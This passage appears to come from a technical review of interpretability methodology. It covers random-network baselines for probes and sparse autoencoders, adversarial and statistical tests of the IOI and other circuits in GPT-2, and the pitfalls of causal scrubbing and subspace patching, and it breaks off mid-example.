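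Selectivity is a weak measure in one respect: Hewitt and Liang treat success on random labels as the probe's own work, but the activations contribute to it by identifying the word. If that success came only from the probe, the probe should be able to learn random labels from any representations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on a random part-of-speech task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. Low selectivity makes a high score poor evidence that the activations encode grammar, but they may still encode it.

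*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two kinds of random labels to test the same probe. The probe predicts whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well using only their position. The first control gives all activations at the same position one random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so only position remains useful. A probe that beats this second control can distinguish successes from failures at a given position.

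All 50 main probes beat the second control. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On average, the real probes scored 0.284 higher than their controls in one model and 0.263 higher in the other. So position can't be the whole explanation for the probes' scores, which a comparison with guessing could not have shown.

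### Sparse autoencoders without a trained model

The usual evidence that a sparse autoencoder works is that people or language models can label its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this requires a trained model. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each:

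- the normal trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random ones of the same average size and spread;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (embeddings are the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer);
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding at every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

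They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model read texts on which it was active and wrote a label. To score the label, they marked tokens in new examples, and a language model used the label to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though the gap was wider in small models. Only the version with noise in place of embeddings scored close to chance. So a high average score doesn't show that the features come from anything the model learned.

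Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activity on token $i$. A feature active only on "doctor" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The labels for such features can still be accurate. But high entropy doesn't show that a feature is abstract, since the version with noise for embeddings also had high entropy.

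Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version the decoder, which rebuilds the activations, had a random direction for each feature, and these directions never changed. In another, the encoder, which computes the feature values, had fixed random weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

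The results below are for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Concept detection is the accuracy of a probe that reads a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant feature. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing tests whether changing features can, for example, make the model's output place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French.

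| Version | Reconstruction | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on a test of feature labels, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders on the standard measures.

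The claim that the baselines match the trained version is too strong. It relies on the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. The random decoder comes within 0.03 of the trained version on concept detection but falls far behind on editing. Across two language models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per version, the other comparisons are weak evidence that there was no difference.

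The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the reachable 0.6 to about 0.31, concept detection fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. These scores are still respectable, so their main point still holds. A score of about 0.7 on either measure is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

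They attribute the concept detection scores to the same problem that produced the salmon result. The test picks whichever of the dictionary's 73,728 features best separates examples with a concept from examples without it. With that many features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### When a random network really does contain something

A random network does process its input, unlike a dead salmon, which does not respond to photographs. Adding the word "awful" to a review changes the activations of an untrained BERT, and changes them in the same way every time the same network runs. A probe can learn to use this difference. Its success on new reviews is then a correct finding about the activations, and it would hold up if the experiment were repeated, unlike the apparent response in the salmon's voxels.

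Heap and colleagues make a similar point about sparse autoencoders. Suppose that a text's embeddings $x$ are sums of a few active features out of many, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ says which features are active, $D$ holds their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder that finds them has described the activations correctly. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small simulations random networks still seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect matters more in transformers.

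Whether a positive result on a random network is an error therefore depends on the claim. A random network's activations can contain information about sentiment even though the network hasn't learned to represent it. A claim that a trained model learned to represent sentiment should be judged by how far its result exceeds the random network's baseline.

The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. A researcher runs the method on the real model and records a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, then runs it on $B$ randomised models and counts how many score at least as high. The p-value is

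$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models scoring at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random models do as well as the real one, the p-value is $(3+1)/(100+1) = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Twenty random models are enough to reach the 5 per cent level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 random models. In the first, probes used BERT's activations to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random models. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech. They were much more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, but only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random models. The paper warns that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of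 it is already in the embeddings and survives random layers. The sentiment result calls for the same caution, because the trained model's lead grew in later layers and each probe had only 900 sentences from which to fit 768 weights, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference.

The third experiment tested the claim that language models build a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. The random models kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random models.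 This supports the claim that the layers add geographical information, but much of that information was already in the embeddings.

### Choosing what to randomise

If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, the geographical information in the trained embeddings would have counted as part of what the model had learned. That would have been a fair test of whether training produces a map, since the information did come from training, but not of whether the layers build one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several such null models, and the table matches each one to a question it suits.

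| Null model | What it preserves | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Does the result require training? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything? |
| One block of the network reset | The rest of the trained model | Does the result depend on that block? |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
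| An early checkpoint, saved partway through training | What the model had learned by then | Did later training produce the result? |
| Shuffled labels | The model and its activations | Does the score depend on the real labels? |

A badly chosen null, such as rotated activations for a linear probe, can make a test worthless. If $Q$ is a rotation, $a$ the activations and $w$ the probe's weights, then $(Qw)^\top(Qa) = w^\top a$, so a probe can read the same information from the rotated activations as from the originals. The comparison will show no difference however much the model has learned. The same rotation is a good test of a claim about single neurons, because it mixes each neuron with all the others.

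The choice of property also matters, because even a random network's activations can easily reveal anything that depends on which words appear, such as much of sentiment. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on chess, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that chess concepts may not be sparse in the way language concepts are. A property that can't be read from individual tokens would be a harder test of the claim that a model has learned it.

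Many of these controls need little extra computation. Shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require retraining the language model, and researchers can often reuse saved activations. But researchers don't use these controls consistently. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Thirteen had relied on sanity checks of some kind, while eight had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not evaluated whether they were. The sample is small and may not be typical.

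### What the test leaves open

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and randomisation deals with only some of them.

1. Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or comes from uncorrected multiple tests. Ordinary statistics can deal with this.
2. Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher uses a linear probe for something the model stores in a non-linear form.
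3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. Mismatch between measure and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT experiment combines the first and fourth problems. Null models help most with the fourth, because they show how much of a score would remain if the claim were false. They do little about the third, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. The third also affects causal methods, some of which are flexible enough to fit an algorithm to a random network.

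A score that is similar for trained and random networks can't support a claim about learning. But the trained network may still have learned something that the score doesn't measure, as the entropy results show. Heap and colleagues say their findings don't rule out that sparse autoencoders capture something beyond what is in a random transformer.

Passing the randomisation test shows even less about whether an explanation is right. For the two-weight network $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a faulty method might swap the scores, giving $w_2$ to the first input and $w_1$ to the second. Its map changes whenever the weights change, so it passes as well as the correct method does. If $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = 0$, the output depends entirely on the first input, but the faulty map gives all the credit to the second. A researcher could expose the mistake by changing each input in turn and watching the output.

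## On which inputs does a circuit stop describing the model?

When a model has only two inputs, a researcher can check an explanation by changing each one. A language model accepts far too many prompts for that, so researchers usually test a circuit on prompts built from a few templates and report the average result. The average can look good even if the circuit fails on some kinds of prompt. The most closely studied case is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

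### The task and the circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject of the second clause, which appears twice. The model gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such prompts.

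Wang and colleagues claim that the model lists the names, drops any name that appears more than once, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into groups by role:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal where the first one was. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the same information by another route.
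- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the prompt. They read this signal and steer the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary", into the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right name, and backup name mover heads take over if the main ones are ablated.

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences about three unrelated people. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. In the full model, the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John" by 3.56 on average. The circuit came within 0.46 of this, achieving 87 per cent of the model's performance.

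They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still agreed. The gaps between their scores were small when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from different groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

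The 99.3 per cent score compares only the two names. The model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of its IOI prompts right. The 79.7 per cent figure is probably lower than 99.3 per cent because the model sometimes ranks a word such as "the" above both names.

### Prompts that repeat both names

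Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict where the model would go wrong. If the model drops repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary", the correct answer, in 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When they inserted the same kind of sentence about John as a control, the rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

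The prediction was right about the direction of the change, but the model did better than the three-step rule implies. If the model only dropped repeated names, it would have dropped both and chosen wrongly about half the time. Wang and colleagues also mention a simpler rule, choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, which gives "Mary" every time. The two rules agree on all ordinary prompts, so only prompts that repeat "Mary" can distinguish them. On those prompts, the model's error rate falls between the two predictions.

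Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the circuit and the model on prompts of this kind. DoubleIO prompts mention Mary twice and TripleIO prompts mention her three times, while John appears twice in both. They used 200 prompts of each type.

| Prompts | Three-step rule predicts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
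|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Mary" | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | No answer | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | No answer, or "John" if the rule drops only the most repeated name | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A difference of 2.118 means that "Mary" gets about 89 per cent of the two names' combined probability. The model therefore usually succeeds where the rule predicts failure, and the circuit does even better.

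The circuit's success is a side effect of how researchers test it. In the full model, one important S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the ordinary prompts only "John" is repeated, so the original circuit includes a path to the duplicate token heads only from the second "John". Researchers test the circuit by ablating everything outside it, which removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated too. The only signal left steers the circuit away from "John", which is always correct. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 stands for the second mention of the subject.

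They then looked for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits reused every head in the original circuit, and 92 per cent (DoubleIO) and 85 per cent (TripleIO) of the connections overlapped. They conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about which heads take part. But the three-step rule gives no answer on prompts that the model usually gets right, and the original circuit lacks the connections that make the model less sure of "Mary".

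### The worst of a million pairs

Nainani and colleagues chose their prompts by reasoning about the rule. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead ran the IOI circuit and two others on many ordinary prompts and looked at the worst results.

The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a two-digit number higher than 73. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer, completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next parameter. If a function takes the parameters "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the documentation has covered "load" and "size", the answer is "files".

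For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took 1,000 prompts and 1,000 "corrupted" prompts, and tested all one million pairs. They ran the circuit on the first prompt and gave every connection outside it the values from the corrupted prompt. They then computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. Earlier tests had used matched pairs. For example, both IOI prompts in a pair had the same place and object. The new test also paired prompts with different places and objects, because the explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't mention either, so changing them should not matter. The last two columns below come from a separate run with matched pairs.

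| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Worst KL | Mean KL, matched | Worst KL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the worst IOI pair, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and across all the pairs, the circuit also did especially badly on these objects. The suggested explanation is that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

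This hypothesis is reasonable, but the ten pairs are weak evidence for it. Four of them use the same sentence, about Justin giving a kiss to Erica. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt names only men, so gender could be the cause instead. The matched pairs help separate the two explanations, because eight of the ten bad ones that the paper lists involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and in two of those eight both people are men. But all ten bad matched pairs use the phrase "had a lot of fun at", so the template may matter too. New prompts that vary the object, the names and the template separately could settle the question.

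The size of the divergences also calls for some caution. The circuit still ranked the right name first in two of the ten worst IOI pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13 for a single word.

The matched pairs produce smaller divergences than the mixed pairs, but they are stronger evidence against the circuit. A circuit for choosing between two names doesn't have to explain why the model writes a name and not "them", so the mixed pairs partly test a broader claim than Wang and colleagues made. In all ten bad matched pairs, the circuit failed at the task itself by choosing the subject. For example, after a sentence about Stephen and Jacob, the prompt continued "Jacob gave a necklace to", and the circuit answered "Jacob" with high confidence. In four of the ten, the two prompts happened to share a name, which might have caused the mistake, but that can't explain the other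 six.

For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit often output "file", even when the function it was completing had no such parameter. Information about parameter names was therefore reaching the output by a route outside the circuit. The paper gives no confirmed explanation for why the circuit does so much worse on some docstring prompts than on others.

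The greater-than failures were milder and predictable. In the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer always matched the model's. The prompts in these pairs had late start years such as 1694, which allow only the endings 95 to 99. The corrupted prompts always had start years ending in 01, which allow 98 endings. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the allowed endings, the divergence between its outputs on the two prompts is $\ln(98/5) \approx 2.98$. For a start year ending in 50, it is only $\ln(98/49) \approx 0.69$. Any influence from the corrupted prompt will therefore do the most harm when the start year is late.

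This explains which prompts have the highest divergence, but not why it is so high. The matched corrupted prompts also ended in 01, yet none produced a divergence above 0.60, so most of the effect must depend on changing the event or the century. The explanation also assumes that something outside the circuit carries information about the year. In the worst matched pairs, the circuit seems to miss something else, the model's preference for round numbers. After "1520 to 15", the model's top predictions were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22, which are also allowed.

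### Better than random, but not ideal

The worst cases don't tell us how good a circuit is overall. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into a set of statistical tests. They tested the same three circuits, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, and two circuits in transformers compiled from short programs, for which the right answer is known. An ideal circuit should meet three conditions:

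- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed between 40 and 60 per cent.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: every connection should matter. To find out how much an unnecessary connection matters, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new connections. A connection in the original circuit fails if removing it makes no more difference than that.

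| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main results, fail in the appendix |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24 per cent of prompts, and the other circuits found in trained models did so on 10 per cent or fewer. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

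Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant violation, so a flawed circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real violation.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random circuits, a much easier test than comparison with the full model. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary. Strangely, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, but this effect vanished when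 the replacement values were zeros.

The greater-than circuit held up best in the search for bad inputs but failed all three strict tests. Both results can be right, because a circuit does worse in the search if it leaves out something the model uses, and worse on minimality if it includes things the model doesn't need. Having many spare connections may therefore help a circuit do well in the search.

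### Do paraphrases produce different circuits?

So far the circuit has stayed fixed while the prompts changed. Researchers can also search for the circuit again on each new set of prompts. If a method finds a different circuit each time, any single result may depend on which prompts were sampled.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried this with EAP-IG, an automatic method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. They also counted how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's. The table gives averages over three models.

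| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Share of answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts, so that some appear twice and others not at all | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generate new prompts in the same way | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 89 at an overlap of 0.8 and about 72 at 0.56. Paraphrasing changed the circuits least, which is surprising because resampling adds no new prompts. But the paraphrasing row covers only two of the three tasks, IOI and greater-than. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for the third, subject–verb agreement (choosing "walks" or "walk" to match the noun), which may partly explain the smaller change.

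Changing the method's settings could matter even more. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model, a circuit's overlap with the typical one ranged from 0.071 to 1. However, these circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model at least 69 per cent of the time. Since they were poor explanations of the model, the variation among them is weak evidence of whether good circuits are stable.

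Even good circuits can have different connections and still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must answer D. They built five sets of prompts, four with words at different frequency levels from rare to common and one with a mix. They extracted three circuits for each set in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

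Circuits found with different sets of prompts had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found little evidence that the models copy rare words in a special way. When they ran the circuits on one another's prompts, connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between sets also gave no sign of different computations.

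The paper calls this phantom specialization and suggests that it happens because a model has several routes that can do the same job. The search for a circuit removes connections one at a time, and small differences between prompts determine which of two equivalent routes it removes first.

To check that their procedure could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The procedure detected the difference in six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model. On the copying task, the smallest advantage it could reliably detect was about 1 to 3 percentage points in accuracy, so smaller advantages may exist.

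The results also depended on testing only the connections that the search had selected. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every selected component, as researchers often do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

This weakens the inference from "the circuits differ" to "the mechanisms differ", but it doesn't show that paraphrases of IOI prompts share one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts but kept the sentence structure. They cite a 2026 study by Franco and others in which circuits for individual IOI prompts fell into families related to the prompts' templates. Running each family's circuit on the other families' prompts would test whether those differences are phantoms too. A single run of a search isn't enough to support a claim that the model must use one particular connection.

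### Unit tests for a circuit

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) starts from the observation that an intervention can change the target behaviour for many reasons, for example because it damages the model generally or affects a particular word. The paper proposes four tests for claims about circuits and features, similar to the unit tests programmers write to check that one part of a program does what it should. The table applies these tests to the IOI circuit.

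| Test | Example for IOI | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive rewrites | The same heads matter when the sentence begins "After lunch" | The heads respond to one template |
| Fail on matched negatives | Ablating the duplicate token heads changes little if Paul gives the drink, so that no name is repeated | The heads respond to names in general |
| Spare other behaviour | Ablating the circuit leaves answers to greater-than prompts intact | The ablation damages the whole model |
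| Beat cheap baselines | The circuit does better than an equally large set of random connections | Any set of that size would do |

The results form a "specificity frontier", a plot of the effect on the target behaviour against the damage to other behaviour as the intervention gets stronger. This keeps a researcher from making an effect look impressive just by intervening harder. In a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compact version of GPT-2, looking only at the target behaviour could hide failures involving particular words and negation. The paper proposes the tests for catching false claims, not for finding new circuits, and the pilot is too small to show how often they would catch such claims.

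Research software already does some of this. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares a circuit with random ones of the same size and with the connections that have the largest weights. It also checks whether different samples of prompts lead to the same circuit. *MechRL* (2026) includes a similar comparison with random circuits and also measures how much of the published, human-made circuit a new one recovers. That last check could give a more accurate circuit a lower score, because the published IOI circuit contains connections that Shi and colleagues could remove and lacks others that Nainani and colleagues had to add.

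The hardest test for a circuit to pass may be that removing it leaves other behaviour intact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports on two kinds of circuit, both of which had passed tests of necessity. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, were consistent across examples of a task but overlapped heavily between tasks, and removing one damaged other tasks as much as its own. Removing a circuit made of single neurons damaged its own task far more than others, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

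Researchers disagree more about what a circuit is supposed to be than about these results. Wang and colleagues had already found that the IOI circuit's induction heads, and most of its name movers, also help continue repeated sequences of random words. That finding refutes the claim that these heads exist only for IOI. If the claim is instead that they carry out IOI among other tasks, we should expect ablating the circuit to damage those other tasks too. That damage makes ablation a poor way to remove one behaviour from a model without affecting the rest.

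## Can an intervention test favour the wrong explanation?

Ablation can also mislead researchers who use it to judge a circuit, because replacing the outputs of everything outside the circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. The resulting score measures how the circuit behaves in an altered network, where a wrong explanation may do better than a right one.

### Swapping everything a hypothesis allows

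*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a general procedure for intervention tests. It treats a hypothesis as a set of permitted swaps. For example, if a neuron records only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its activation on an input that starts with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on one that starts with 8.

Suppose that a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. To test the claim on the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

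1. For D, it picks a random input with the same combined answer, "yes", such as (1, 9, 2).
2. For A, it picks an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) about the first number, such as (2, 8, 8). For B, it picks one that agrees about the second number, such as (7, 4, 0).
3. For C, and for the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore, it takes values from any random input.
4. It runs the network with all these swaps in place at once and records the loss, a measure of error.

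After many repetitions, the algorithm compares the average loss with the model's normal loss and with the loss when the labels are shuffled:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\% .$$

A score of 100 per cent means that the swaps did no harm on average. Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. One claim was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of each kind. Another was that a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. A hypothesis with details of how the first two heads work recovered 88 per cent of performance, and one with details of the third recovered 84 per cent. A hypothesis with both sets of details recovered only 72 per cent, because each added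 detail permits more swaps.

The procedure also exposed a gap in a popular account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The simple version recovered only 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer model. The figure rose to 86 per cent after the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added some other paths for information. It is not entirely clear how to interpret such percentages, and one of the researchers later admitted to being "pretty confused" about them.

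### A wrong hypothesis with a perfect score

A false hypothesis can pass this test. Suppose a network receives three digits and a final number that is 1 or −1, each half the time. It should add up all four numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. A researcher wrongly claims that the network ignores the final number, so the algorithm may replace that number with the one from any other input. The table shows what happens when the digits are 4, 9 and 6.

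| Real final number | Number swapped in | Right answer | Network's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average error is still 2 and the false hypothesis scores 100 per cent. The swaps reduce the error on some inputs and increase it on others, and these changes cancel. This can happen only if the network already makes mistakes, because a perfect network has no errors for a swap to remove.

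Comparing the network's answers before and after the swap would reveal the problem, since they differ by 2 in half of the cases. Looking for the most damaging swap that the hypothesis permits would also reveal it, since always putting in 1 raises the average error to 3. Average loss is still useful when part of a model's output is random noise, because a direct comparison penalises an explanation of the model's success for failing to reproduce the noise.

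Redwood Research acknowledges a related weakness. A hypothesis gets a higher score if it leaves out parts of the model that only hurt performance on the tested prompts, as the negative name mover heads do in the IOI circuit. That gain can hide the loss from leaving out something useful. Redwood proposes letting a critic add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. If the hypothesis already mentions everything important, these additions should have little effect on the score.

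### Should a test keep the model in normal states?

The choice of replacement values can decide the result. Suppose that a later layer multiplies its answer by a component's output, which is always close to 5. Setting the component to zero makes every answer zero, while resampling might replace 5.1 with 4.9 and change almost nothing. The first result reflects the network's need for an output near 5, and the second reflects how little information that output carries about the particular input.

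Redwood Research argues that researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean the second thing, and so should resample. Zero and mean ablation can put a model into states it never normally reaches, with unpredictable effects on its performance. A true explanation of how the model works on ordinary inputs might therefore fail a test that uses either method.

Resampling reduces this risk but does not remove it. Each value comes from a real input, but the combination may not resemble any real input. Testing the full hypothesis about brackets mixes values from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

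But some false explanations pass tests that keep the model in normal states. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, such as "doctor" and "male" if every doctor is a man. To separate them, a researcher has to change one without the other, which puts the model in a state that no sentence in the data produces. If the explanation fails in that state, the result refutes a claim about how the model would respond to a female doctor, but not a claim limited to sentences like those in the data.

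More extreme interventions are not necessarily harder tests. A 2026 experiment compared candidate subcircuits of a small network. Two of them matched the full network equally well on noisy and unusual inputs, but one followed it slightly more closely when the experimenters changed neurons inside the subcircuits to other values from their normal range. When they used extreme values instead, most of the subcircuits passed.

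The likely reason is that the network's neurons used the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1. It turns 0.5 into 0.46 and 1 into 0.76, but 3 into 0.995 and 10 into almost exactly 1. Two subcircuits that send very different large numbers into such a neuron therefore get nearly the same output. Extreme changes to neurons outside the subcircuits instead made every subcircuit fail. This suggests the excluded neurons can matter, but it gives no reason to prefer one subcircuit to another.

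### Waking a dormant direction

Researchers sometimes patch only part of a component's activations, along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

$$a' = a_{\text{base}} + v\,\bigl(v \cdot (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})\bigr).$$

The intervention changes only how far the activations extend along $v$. Even if the model's answer then changes to match the source input, the model may not store the relevant feature along $v$.

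Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this inference can fail. The patch can produce the expected answer by activating a dormant pathway, one that ordinary inputs leave unused. A small invented network shows how. Its output should be 1 or −1, and it gets the right value $r$ by some route that doesn't involve the component under study. The component has two neurons. The first, $n_1$, always equals the right answer, but no later layer reads it. The second, $n_2$, is always zero, but later layers would add twice its value to the output if it changed. The output is therefore

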